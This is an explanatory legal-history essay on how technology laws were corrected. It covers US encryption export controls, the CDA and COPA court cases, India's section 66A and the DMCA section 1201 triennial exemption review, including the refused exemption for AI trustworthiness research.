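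Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and they still had to report some exports. The embargo on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place. The government kept part of what the intelligence agencies wanted, including a review of most new commercial products before export.

The United States corrected its encryption export rules a little over seven years after the 40-bit conditions were published in October 1992, although the munitions rule itself was older. The correction came about three years and seven months after the National Research Council's report, whereas Britain took 24 years to act on its Royal Commission's advice about the speed limit.

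### Why the government gave way

Commerce Secretary William Daley said the new rules adjusted to the "marketplace realities" that companies faced abroad, according to the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000). It was never clear how much revenue U.S. companies had lost because of the export controls. One industry survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. National security officials thought the industry's figures for lost sales were considerably overstated. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was more worried about the future, because a company that had built its systems around foreign software would find it expensive to switch back.

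Foreign competition made that worry more credible. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones about as good as the American ones. The Council checked brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses, such as a British product's acceptance of a one-character key, but it didn't think comparable American products were better on average. Foreign companies were therefore a greater threat for the future than they were in 1996.

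By 2000 foreign governments were adding to the pressure. American companies feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised in its January rule to respond if the EU did so. In October the bureau removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government customers for exports to the EU and eight other countries. This is good evidence that officials were paying attention to what foreign governments did.

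The courts probably had more influence on source code than on commercial products. Bernstein and Junger were suing over source code, and the January rule relaxed controls on it more than the September announcement had promised. The bureau said that it was partly taking account of open-source software development, but it also had two appeals pending on that issue. The lawsuits are a weaker explanation for why the bureau let companies sell finished products, since the Ninth Circuit's ruling on source code didn't cover them. The government was also not certain to lose, since it had won Junger's case at trial and obtained a rehearing in Bernstein's.

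The controls restrained large companies but did not stop determined people. Once someone had copied a program abroad, others could copy it without limit. A company could also sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add it. In 1994 the State Department suggested that someone could lawfully post encryption software online if the file or directory name changed every few minutes and a notice restricted it to Americans and Canadians. The government had opened a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann for publishing encryption software on the internet, but it could not recall the copies. Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the controls because they had too much to lose. The controls therefore most restricted the firms whose customers were least likely to be intelligence targets, though those customers also produced much of the ordinary traffic that the agencies wanted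 to read.

Commercial pressure, driven by the prospect of foreign competition, probably did the most to free finished products from export controls, while the lawsuits did the most to free source code. EFF's machine showed that a small charity could break 56-bit encryption in days, which made the 56-bit compromise hard to defend. All these pressures peaked between 1998 and 2000, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

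### The statutes stayed in place

The executive branch made all these changes by order or regulation. The Arms Export Control Act remained in force. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the Commerce Department's list, had expired on August 20, 1994, and Congress had not replaced it.

The controls should have ended when the statute they depended on expired, but President Clinton declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under a separate emergency powers statute. He renewed the emergency every August. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls*, Clinton (1996) relied on the same emergency when he moved encryption to the Commerce Department. Because the president could continue the controls without Congress, the sunset clause did not force a new vote.

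This arrangement helped the correction, because the Commerce Department could act in January 2000 without waiting for Congress to agree on a bill. It also made the correction less secure, because a later president could restore the limits the same way. The Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models in 2026, and it can tighten such controls as quickly as it can loosen them.

### Export-grade keys in 2015

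The 40-bit limit also survived in software. A web browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s many servers supported weak "export-grade" methods so that people with the export version of a browser could connect. After January 2000 companies no longer needed those methods, but the new rule did not require their removal. Many administrators left them switched on because they caused no visible trouble when unused.

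In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited servers' continued support for export-grade keys. An attacker who controlled a café's wireless network, for example, could alter the opening messages between a customer's modern browser and her bank so that the bank's server received a request for an export-grade key. If the server still supported such keys, it sent one. In FREAK, faulty browsers accepted the weak key although they had not asked for it. Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so even a browser that followed the protocol correctly could be at risk.

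The weak point was the key exchange, in which the two computers agree on a secret key. The 1992 conditions had capped the public keys for this step at 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than secret keys to be equally secure, because an attacker can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. In 1996 the National Research Council considered about 1,024 bits appropriate just to protect a 56-bit DES key. By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit key with rented or university computers, then read or change the customer's traffic.

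The customer and the bank both had strong encryption, but an attacker could force them to use the weakest method their software would accept. Browser makers could do much of the work of removing that method through updates, but server administrators also had to disable export-grade keys, 15 years after the Commerce Department had stopped limiting key lengths.

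## Online speech laws struck down in the United States and India

Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended without a final ruling because officials rewrote the rules he was challenging. They could not rewrite the US *Communications Decency Act* (1996), or CDA, the first federal attempt to keep sexual material on the internet away from children. Congress had written the offences into the statute, so only Congress or a court could remove them.

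### What the 1996 Act made a crime

The CDA was one of seven titles in a law meant mainly to reduce the regulation of telecommunications. Committees had held extensive hearings on the other six titles, but the CDA's two disputed offences began as a Senate amendment, which the Senate approved without a hearing. Senator Patrick Leahy complained afterwards that the Senate had acted "willy-nilly". The Justice Department had told Congress that the CDA was unnecessary, because prosecutors could already charge people with obscenity, child pornography and soliciting children.

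The first offence was knowingly sending an "obscene or indecent" message to someone the sender knew was under 18. The second covered anything that showed or described sexual or excretory activities or organs in terms "patently offensive" by community standards. It was a crime to send such material to a minor or display it where a minor could see it. Each violation carried up to two years in prison. Senders had a defence if they had taken effective steps to keep minors out or had asked for a credit card or an adult identification number.

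In the United States, the First Amendment does not protect obscene material, so Congress may ban it outright. Since 1973 a work has counted as obscene only if it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, lustful) interest, shows in a patently offensive way sexual conduct that a statute specifically defines, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Adults have a right to send and receive indecent material, which does not meet that test.

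### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), a seven-justice majority of the US Supreme Court struck down restrictions on "indecent" and "patently offensive" online material. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress had not defined "indecent". The government argued that "patently offensive" could not be too vague because it came from the obscenity test, but Congress had taken only one part of that three-part test and left out the parts that narrowed it. Stevens compared the phrase to the word "trunk", which alone could mean luggage or the base of a tree but is clear in a three-part description of a grey animal. Congress had chosen this breadth deliberately. The members who settled the final text had rejected amendments that would have limited the restrictions to material harmful to minors, or to material without redeeming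 value.

The law was meant to limit only what children saw, but it also restricted speech among adults, because a sender usually could not tell who was reading. The trial judges found no effective way to check anyone's age in email, newsgroups or chat rooms. Someone posting to a chat group of 100 people had to assume that at least one was a minor, and so could not legally send the group anything indecent. Anyone who objected to a discussion could silence it by logging on and announcing that his 17-year-old was present.

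Websites could check credit cards, and commercial pornographers already did, but the trial judges found that most noncommercial speakers could not afford to. The defence therefore protected pornographers better than it protected groups such as the Critical Path AIDS Project, which posted safer-sex instructions in street language that teenagers would understand. Because anyone in the country could read a website, the least tolerant community could set the standard for everyone. Stevens gave the example of a father who emails information about birth control to his 17-year-old at college. The father could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive, even if nobody at home did.

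The CDA restricted speech because of its content, so the Court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test. The government had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children equally well, and it had not done so. The justices mentioned several alternatives, including exceptions for material with artistic or educational value and separate rules for commercial websites and chat rooms. The trial judges had also found that reasonably effective software for parents would soon be widely available, although in 1996 it could not screen images.

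Neither the plaintiffs nor the justices disputed that the government had a compelling interest in protecting children. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, saw the CDA as an attempt to create "adult zones" online, which she thought Congress could do if it drafted the law properly. She would have kept the bans on sending restricted material where the sender knew every recipient was a minor. The government relied on a 1968 case that upheld a New York ban on selling sexual magazines to minors. Stevens replied that the New York law, unlike the CDA, let parents buy the magazines for their children, covered only commercial sales, excluded material with redeeming social importance, and applied only to buyers under 17.

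The Court removed the words "or indecent" from the first offence, which left the ban on sending obscene messages to minors in force. It struck down the second offence entirely. Section 230, another part of the CDA, survived because the plaintiffs had not challenged it. Some members of the House had offered it as a substitute for the Senate's criminal offences, but Congress enacted both. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and services that block offensive material in good faith are protected. One of the section's stated aims was to encourage filtering software, and the existence of that alternative to criminal penalties helped the challenge to the offences succeed.

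### From signature to ruling in 504 days

Congress had expected a lawsuit. Section 561 of the US Congress' *Public Law 104-104* (1996), the telecommunications law that contained the CDA, required a panel of three federal trial court judges to hear any claim that the CDA was unconstitutional on its face. If the panel struck down any part, the losing side could appeal directly to the Supreme Court within 20 days, and the Court had to take the case. An ordinary challenge starts before one judge and then goes to a court of appeals, and the Supreme Court can decline to hear it. Three-judge panels had once been routine for constitutional challenges to federal statutes, but Congress largely abolished them in 1976 after critics complained in the 1960s and 1970s that hundreds of them a year burdened the courts.

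President Clinton signed the law on February 8, 1996, and 20 plaintiffs sued immediately. A week later, a judge temporarily blocked the "indecent" part of the first offence. The government agreed not to prosecute anyone for the second offence until the panel ruled on an injunction, but reserved the right to prosecute people later for what they posted in the meantime. The panel's ruling, *Adjudication on Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, June 11, 1996), blocked the second offence completely and the first except as it applied to obscenity and child pornography. The Supreme Court heard argument the following March and ruled on June 26, 1997.

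The whole case took 504 days, and the panel took 124 of them. The law was therefore less than a year and a half old when it was corrected, compared with 31 years for Britain's red flag law as it applied to cars.

The fast route also limited what the Court could do. The government asked the justices to strike down only the CDA's unconstitutional applications. Stevens answered that section 561 gave the Court power to hear challenges to the law on its face, so it could not turn the case into a dispute about particular applications. He added that the text was so open-ended that narrowing it would have meant rewriting the law.

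### Ten years for the second attempt

Congress tried again sixteen months later with the *Child Online Protection Act* (1998), or COPA. This time it held hearings and drafted the law to answer *Reno* point by point. COPA covered only the web, where age checks were possible, and left out email and chat rooms. It applied only to people who posted the material as a regular part of a business. It defined "harmful to minors" with a three-part test modelled on the obscenity test and excluded anything with serious value for minors. A minor was anyone under 17. Congress had therefore adopted three of the four limits that Stevens had found in the New York magazine law. It also cut the maximum prison term to six months, though fines could reach $50,000 for each day of an intentional violation.

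The US Congress did not provide for fast judicial review this time. COPA's six sections cover its title, findings, offences, a notice that internet providers must give customers, a study commission and a start date, and none mentions judicial review. Courthouse News reports that COPA became law on October 21, 1998, and that the challengers sued the next day. According to the ACLU, a single judge, Lowell Reed, heard the case and issued a preliminary injunction on February 1, 1999, which the Justice Department then challenged in a court of appeals.

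The court of appeals upheld the injunction in 2000 for a reason Reed had not relied on: judging the web by community standards would let the least tolerant town set the limits for everyone. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that this alone did not make the law overbroad, and sent the case back. The court of appeals then upheld the injunction again on many other grounds. In June 2004 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, but it said the evidence about filtering software was five years out of date and ordered a trial. Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey* dates the trial to October 2006 and the permanent injunction to March 2007. After another appeal, the Supreme Court ended the case on January 21, 2009, by refusing to hear it, as JURIST's *Child Online Protection Act dead after high court declines to hear* (2009) reported.

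Judge Reed found at trial that filters were less restrictive than COPA and more effective, according to Stanford CIS (2008), a centre at Stanford Law School. Filters could also block foreign websites and material outside the web. COPA itself had required a 19-member commission to report within a year on ways of protecting children. The commission's finding that filters worked better than age checks helped the law's challengers, and the Supreme Court cited it.

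In the Justice Department's last petition, *Mukasey v. ACLU*, Garre, Katsas and colleagues (2008) objected that Reed had not considered how many parents did not use the filters available to them. The department added that filters made mistakes and that a child could use a computer without one. It compared COPA to state laws that make shops keep sexual magazines behind a screen or in a sealed wrapper but still let adults buy them. These were serious arguments, and four justices had voted against the injunction in 2004.

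### What the slow route cost

COPA's case lasted 3,745 days, more than seven times as long as the CDA's, partly because it had no fast route. The case went to the court of appeals three times and spent about three and a half years there. It spent nearly four more years before the Supreme Court or on its way there, and the trial that the Court ordered in 2004 took almost three years. A fast route would have eliminated the time in the court of appeals, but it would not necessarily have shortened the other delays.

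COPA was also harder to judge, because Congress had removed the CDA's most obvious faults. Under the CDA, a parent could have gone to prison for an email about contraception, and no justice defended the whole law. Judging COPA required evidence on whether filtering software worked better than age checks.

The delay did little direct harm, because prosecutors never enforced COPA. The law was due to take effect 30 days after enactment, but a judge issued a restraining order on November 19, 1998, the day before the deadline. ACLU's *Supreme Court Refuses To Revive Online Censorship Law* confirms that COPA had not taken effect ten years after it passed. The CDA, by contrast, took effect when the president signed it. For its first four months, people who posted patently offensive material had only the government's temporary promise not to prosecute. COPA's 30-day waiting period and a quick injunction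 therefore protected speakers better than the CDA's fast route did.

The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) took ten years and three months to correct if correction means the final ruling, or 29 days if it means the first order that stopped enforcement. The 29-day figure better reflects the harm to speakers, but it leaves out the effects of the uncertainty that followed. For ten years, website owners could not know whether a higher court would lift the injunction, the parties kept paying lawyers, and Congress had no final answer on what kind of law it could pass.

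One advantage of the slow case was that by 2007 Reed could examine software that people were using, whereas the Supreme Court in 1997 had to rely on a prediction that parents would soon have good software. A court that rules quickly on a new technology may have little evidence about how it works in practice, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Fast rulings that upheld the law

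Congress again included a fast route for court challenges in the Children's Internet Protection Act of December 2000, which required public libraries to install filters if they took certain federal money. A three-judge panel heard eight days of testimony and struck the law down on May 31, 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Halts Internet Limits* (2002) reported that the judges found the filters blocked students researching breast cancer while letting some pornography through. The Department of Justice's *United States v. American Library Association* (2002) shows that the government appealed directly to the Supreme Court on June 20, the last day allowed.

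In June 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2003), a law firm, explains that Rehnquist and three other justices thought libraries already had broad discretion over what to stock, and that Congress could set limits on programmes it paid for. The panel's doubts about filters did not win the case for the libraries, just as other doubts about filters had not saved COPA. The legal questions differed because the library law attached a condition to government money, whereas COPA threatened publishers with prison, so the government had to show that filters would be less effective than the law.

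The law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores provided another kind of fast court review. President Biden signed it on April 24, 2024. Challengers had to file within 165 days, directly in the federal court of appeals in Washington, skipping the trial court. The court of appeals upheld the law on December 6. The Supreme Court heard argument on January 10, 2025 and upheld the law unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, two days before the ban was due to start. The justices assumed that the law affected free speech, but accepted that Congress had good reason to worry about China collecting data on some 170 million American users. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that, with only days to decide, he was less certain than he would have liked.

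| Law | Fast route | Days from signature to the end of the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act | Yes | 504 | Bans on indecent and patently offensive material struck down |
| Child Online Protection Act | No | 3,745 | Permanently blocked |
| Children's Internet Protection Act | Yes | 914 | Upheld |
| TikTok divestiture law | Yes | 268 | Upheld |

Four cases are too few to show how much time a fast route saves, but they show that it doesn't favour challengers. All three fast cases ended within about two and a half years, and the government won two of them. A legislature that believes its law is sound therefore has a reason to include such a clause, because it gets an early ruling and firms have less reason to delay compliance while they wait to see whether the law survives.

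The Supreme Court quickly upheld the law banning TikTok, but President Trump declined to apply it. On January 20, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the order several times.

### A new standard for age checks

The U.S. Supreme Court changed its approach to age checks in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. A 2023 Texas law required commercial websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law six to three.

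Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority in *Reno*, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that adults have no right to avoid being asked. He therefore considered the burden on adults incidental, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but the law does not have to be the least restrictive option. Evidence that filters work better, which had defeated COPA, is no longer enough to defeat a law requiring proof of age for such material.

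Thomas distinguished the earlier cases without overruling them. He treated the CDA and COPA as bans on speech that offered age checks only as a defence, whereas the Texas law directly required the checks. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny under its precedents, including *Reno* and the COPA ruling. She thought the Texas law might pass that test, but wanted the state to prove that it did.

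It is unclear whether COPA would survive today. It had no one-third threshold, so it could apply to a general website that regularly posted a small amount of sexual material for profit, and Reed thought its definition of commercial purposes was too broad. But a version modeled on the Texas law probably would survive. Courts treated the idea behind the 1998 law, that commercial websites should check ages, as constitutional overreach in 2009 but not in 2025. Whether a court finds overreach depends on the legal test as well as the law, and the test can change.

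### Section 66A after the ruling

India's section 66A, the ban on "annoying" online messages, came into force in October 2009. It became notorious in November 2012, when police near Mumbai arrested two young women over a Facebook post that questioned the shutdown of the city after a politician's death. Shreya Singhal, a law student, challenged the section in the Supreme Court of India. The Court left the section in force during the case, but in 2013 it told states not to let police make such arrests without a senior officer's approval.

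On March 24, 2015, the Court struck down the whole section in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. Justice Rohinton Nariman drew on *Reno* to explain why the wording was too vague. The section did not define words such as "annoyance", so neither a user nor a police officer could tell what was illegal. India's constitution also allows Parliament to restrict speech only for listed purposes, such as public order and defamation, and preventing annoyance is not among them. The section had been in effect for about five years and five months.

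Police kept using section 66A after the ruling. In 2019 the People's Union for Civil Liberties told the Court about this, and the Court ordered copies of the 2015 judgment sent to every high court, state government and police chief. The cases continued. In 2021 the group returned and told the Court that police had brought 1,307 new cases since the ruling, and that 745 cases under the section were still pending that March in district courts in 11 states. The two figures measure different things, so they cannot be added together. Many of the accused also faced other charges, and police might have pursued some of them without section 66A. But all 1,307 cases cited an offence that no longer existed. Nariman, one of the judges who heard the complaint, called the situation terrible.

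The national government replied that policing was the states' responsibility. In October 2022, the Court forbade further prosecutions under section 66A and ordered every state's police chief and home secretary to pass the instruction on to their officers. It also ordered that the section be removed from pending cases, though other charges could continue.

American judges did not face this problem with the CDA or COPA, partly because both injunctions named the attorney general, to whom federal prosecutors answer. In India, officers at thousands of local police stations could register a case, and the offence was still on the statute book. The Court needed two more rounds of orders, over seven and a half years, to tell officers that the offence was void.

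## The American ban on tools that break digital locks, and its three-yearly review

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress required officials to consider every three years whether to exempt particular uses, rather than leaving the courts to correct the ban. Because the ban has no expiry date, an exempted use becomes illegal again after three years unless officials exempt it again.

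### Locks and the tools that open them

A digital lock is a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201 makes it illegal to bypass one without the copyright owner's permission. It also bans making, importing or selling devices, software and services whose main purpose is to bypass locks. Deliberately breaking either ban for profit carries a prison sentence of up to five years for a first offence.

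People can break section 1201 without infringing copyright. American law permits "fair use", which includes copying short passages for criticism or teaching. Showing a minute of film in class is probably fair use, but a lecturer who has to decrypt the disc first breaks section 1201 unless an exemption applies. The ban also covers software, because it is copyrighted too. Manufacturers put locked software into tractors, hospital scanners and 3D printers, so a law meant to stop piracy came to restrict repairs to these machines.

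Congress had good reason to worry about piracy. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains, digital technology lets people make near-perfect copies and distribute them on a vast scale, and Congress wanted to support the locks that copyright owners used to prevent this. Copyright owners also want the tools banned because few people can break encryption themselves, but one skilled programmer can write software that lets anyone do it. The seller of that software can't tell whether a buyer is a lecturer or a pirate, and nobody can recall the copies already sold.

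### From petition to expiry

The House Commerce Committee feared that the ban on bypassing digital locks would block lawful uses, so Congress added the review as a "fail-safe". Congress also delayed that ban until October 2000 so that the first review could finish beforehand, but the ban on tools took effect at once.

The review begins when the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, invites petitions. Anyone may ask it to exempt a particular class of works, such as the software in 3D printers. The Office's notice for the current cycle, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), describes the next steps. The Office groups the petitions and takes written comments from supporters, then from opponents, then from supporters again. It holds hearings and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency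 in the Commerce Department. The head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights, then recommends which exemptions to grant, and the Librarian of Congress decides.

This review ends in a binding rule, while some reviews of other laws produce only a report. In practice the Register decides. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, found only one case in which the Librarian overruled the Register's office, a 2010 decision to let blind people use text-to-speech software on locked ebooks.

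Petitioners must prove that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses in the next three years. Mere inconvenience isn't enough, and uncertainty about whether a use is lawful doesn't count in their favor.

Petitioners also have to take part for more than a year. In the 2021 cycle, FloSports, a sports streaming company, asked for an exemption for recording livestreamed events. It filed nothing in that cycle's later rounds, and no one else developed the case in enough detail. The Copyright Office rejected the request as unclear, although 230 people had signed a comment supporting it.

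### Permission without the tools

The statute lets the Librarian exempt the act of bypassing a lock but not the sale of tools for doing so. A film lecturer may therefore be allowed to decrypt a disc, but a company that sells her the software to do it breaks the law. She has to write the program herself or find one that someone else distributed illegally. Congress did better with some of the statute's permanent exemptions, such as the one for encryption research, which can extend to tools.

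The ban on tools makes sense for film discs, because software that unlocks a disc for a lecturer also unlocks it for a pirate. It makes less sense for hospital scanners, because their operating software is of little use to anyone without a scanner. But the Librarian of Congress cannot allow tools for scanners while banning them for discs, however strong the evidence. The review therefore helps people with technical skills much more than it helps everyone else.

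### Phone unlocking, 2006 to 2014

American mobile networks used to sell many phones with software that stopped them from working on rival networks. Removing this restriction is called unlocking. The Librarian exempted it from section 1201 in 2006 and again in 2010. In October 2012, on the Register's recommendation, the Librarian ended the exemption for phones bought after January 26, 2013.

The Register had two main reasons. Customers could now buy many phones already unlocked, and networks would often unlock others on request. Recent court rulings had also weakened the argument that people who bought a phone owned the copy of the software on it. NTIA wanted to keep the exemption.

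At that time the Office considered every exemption from scratch in each cycle, so supporters had to prove the need for unlocking a third time, despite evidence that the market had improved. If the exemption had helped make unlocked phones common, that was now a reason to end it. Nobody had to show that unlocking had harmed copyright owners.

More than 114,000 people signed a petition asking the White House to reverse the Librarian's decision. In March 2013 the White House agreed with them, but the next review would not finish until 2015. Congress therefore passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on August 1, 2014, about 21 months after the decision.

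The Act restored the 2010 exemption and let owners ask someone else to unlock a phone for them. It did not lift the ban on selling tools that break digital locks. It also did not make the exemption permanent, so the Librarian has had to renew it in every three-yearly review since.

Congress was repairing damage done by the review. The exemption had an expiry date, like the temporary relaxation of encryption controls in 1996, so the restriction returned when officials did not renew the exemption.

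### Simpler renewals

Since the 2018 cycle, the Copyright Office has made it easier to keep an exemption. A petitioner fills in a short form, explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption, and signs a declaration that nothing important has changed. The Office relies on its earlier evidence unless opponents show that new facts or court rulings have made that evidence unreliable. In the 2024 cycle, opponents filed six comments against four exemptions, but none of the comments met this standard.

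The number of exempted classes in the published rules rose from two in 2000 to four in 2003, six in 2006 and 2010, eight in 2012, ten in 2015, 14 in 2018 and 21 in 2021. The Office also uses a finer count, which separates, for example, film clips for documentaries from film clips for university teaching. By that count there were 26 exemptions in 2021. In 2024 the Librarian renewed 25 of them and added two, one for repairing the equipment that shops and restaurants use to prepare food and one for reading the data that vehicles collect.

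The Librarian did not renew the twenty-sixth exemption because nobody filed the petition for it, a form that takes only a couple of paragraphs. The exemption had let disabled people bypass locks on video games so that they could use alternative controllers. The Register had thought the case for it so strong that she wanted Congress to make it permanent, but the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) explains that she could not recommend renewal without a petition.

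The 2024 exemptions took effect on October 28 of that year, and the tenth cycle began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office received 43 renewal petitions, many of them for the same exemptions. On October 28, 2026, it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every exemption but one. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) describes an exemption that nobody opposed, which lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. Another exemption lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks to assemble large collections of texts and films for computer analysis. The Office confirmed in its notice that this includes compiling data to train AI models, according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026).

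The exception is medical device repair. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, also objected in the previous cycle but missed the deadline. This time it filed sworn statements that manufacturers sell their diagnostic software and maintenance documents separately from the machines, and protect them with different locks. The Office decided that these statements might make its earlier evidence unreliable. Trimedx, a company that services hospital equipment, says that locks have forced it to choose between paying the manufacturer's inflated prices and leaving a device out of use.

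The exemption remains in force until October 2027, but its supporters now have to prove their case again, as supporters of phone unlocking did in 2012. Their one advantage is that on September 1, 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the device makers' challenge to the exemption and ruled that this kind of repair is fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. The first comments on this and nine other groups of proposals are due on December 7, 2026.

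### Who pays for the review

Even simplified, the review takes a lot of work. Weinberg counted 96 organizations and individuals that took part in the 2024 cycle and together filed more than 1,000 pages. Of the 78 that supported exemptions, 62 had no direct financial interest in the result, while 16 of the 18 opponents had one. Between 2010 and 2021, more than 70 participants submitted over 1,200 pages about one exemption, which lets film-makers use short clips in documentaries and parodies.

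Weinberg argues that the ban on bypassing locks isn't worth this effort. He found 34 lawsuits from the three years to October 2024 that included a claim under the ban. Only 12 had much to do with the ban's purpose, and about half of those came from one maker of engineering software. All 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement, so the copyright owners could have sued without section 1201.

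These figures probably understate how much the ban helps copyright owners, because a ban that deters people will produce few lawsuits and Weinberg did not study the separate ban on tools. But the figures do support one of his proposals, which is to apply the ban only when someone bypasses a lock to infringe copyright. Under that rule, copyright owners could still have brought all 12 cases, and lecturers and repairers would no longer need exemptions. A more modest proposal would let the Office renew exemptions without a petition. He estimates that this would have cut the number of participants in 2024 from 96 to 63, and it could have preserved the exemption for disabled players.

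### Proposals that Congress has not enacted

In June 2017 the Copyright Office completed a study of section 1201 and asked Congress to amend it. It proposed permanent exemptions for repairing devices, unlocking phones, and helping blind people read ebooks. It also proposed broader permanent exemptions for security testing and encryption research, and asked Congress to empower the Librarian to let people get help using an exemption. It opposed allowing the general sale of tools for lawful uses because it thought pirates would use them too.

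The Copyright Office introduced simpler renewals itself in the next cycle, but Congress has not enacted the rest. In October 2024, a reporter asked whether the review was an efficient long-term approach, and an official replied that "we do invite Congress to consider permanent exemptions", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* reports that in May 2026 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, told Congress the time was right to make some exemptions permanent, including the one for repairing farm machinery.

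The delay after notice is already more than nine years, measured from the 2017 study. The review may be one reason for the delay, because a farmers' group that already has a temporary exemption has less cause to lobby for a permanent one, and Congress can leave each new complaint to the Librarian. Congress did act on phone unlocking, but only after an exemption had ended and many people had noticed.

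### The overbreadth challenge

In July 2016, the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped Matthew Green and Andrew Huang sue to have section 1201 struck down on its face. Green, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book about his work. Huang, an electronics engineer, wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit encrypted video.

They argued that section 1201 was overbroad because it prevented so much fair use. They also called the review a prior restraint, and a similar argument had succeeded for a time in Daniel Bernstein's case about encryption exports.

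On August 2, 2024, the appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in *Green v. Department of Justice*. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to outweigh the law's legitimate ones, such as preventing piracy. It also did not accept that the review was a licensing scheme for speech. People can still argue that section 1201 is unconstitutional as applied to them, but the same court had refused Huang an injunction on that ground in December 2022. Green did not need one because the government conceded that his book would not break the law.

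The case took eight years to reach this ruling. The overbreadth test offered little help to people who wanted to repair a tractor or unlock a phone, because neither activity is speech.

### Research on AI systems

In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Other supporters, including a group of academics, widened the request to cover research on "trustworthiness", which included discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. They worried that the existing exemption for security research might not protect research on problems unrelated to security. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

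Perlmutter agreed that the research was important and found it probably lawful under copyright law. She still recommended refusing the exemption because she concluded that section 1201 was not what stopped the researchers. Their evidence concerned online services such as ChatGPT, and they described three obstacles.

The services required accounts and could suspend researchers who broke their terms. A suspended researcher who opens a new account may break the terms again, but most trial courts had held that using a valid login does not bypass a lock. The services also limited how quickly a user could send requests. Researchers could space their requests out, which Perlmutter considered closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.

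The services also had safeguards against harmful output, which researchers tested with "jailbreak" prompts, requests worded to get a forbidden answer. Perlmutter found no evidence that the systems processed these prompts differently from others. Because an almost unlimited variety of prompts would get an answer, she did not think the safeguards controlled access to a copyrighted work.

An exemption would also have left the companies free to close accounts. In one study that supporters cited, the researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but they did not mention fear of section 1201. Midjourney, an image generator, twice banned a man who had published evidence that it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished his project.

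NTIA agreed that section 1201 did not apply to most of this work. But it supported an exemption because it thought some prompts might break the law, and it believed the academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on them. The Librarian followed the Register's recommendation instead, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records.

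If Perlmutter read the statute correctly, researchers lost little from the refusal, because they don't need an exemption for something already legal. But her reading does not bind the courts, and a researcher who relies on it risks a judge agreeing with NTIA. An exemption would have removed that risk with little apparent loss to copyright owners, since she had found the research itself likely to be fair use. She could not grant one as a precaution, because petitioners in the review must prove that the ban is causing the harm.

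She suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help and invited researchers to return with more evidence. Any exemption granted in the current cycle will take effect in October 2027, more than four years after the first petition.

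## Expiry dates and mandatory reviews in surveillance law

The ban on breaking digital locks has a compulsory review but no expiry date. American surveillance law mostly works the other way round. Congress gave several of its most disputed powers expiry dates. A comparable European Union law of 2006, which made phone companies store records of their customers' calls, had a review clause. Both the American and European laws led to mass storage of phone records, and in both cases an authoritative body found that the storage went too far, so we can compare how quickly a correction followed.

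### Phone records under section 215

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible things", such as a company's records, for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The FBI needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

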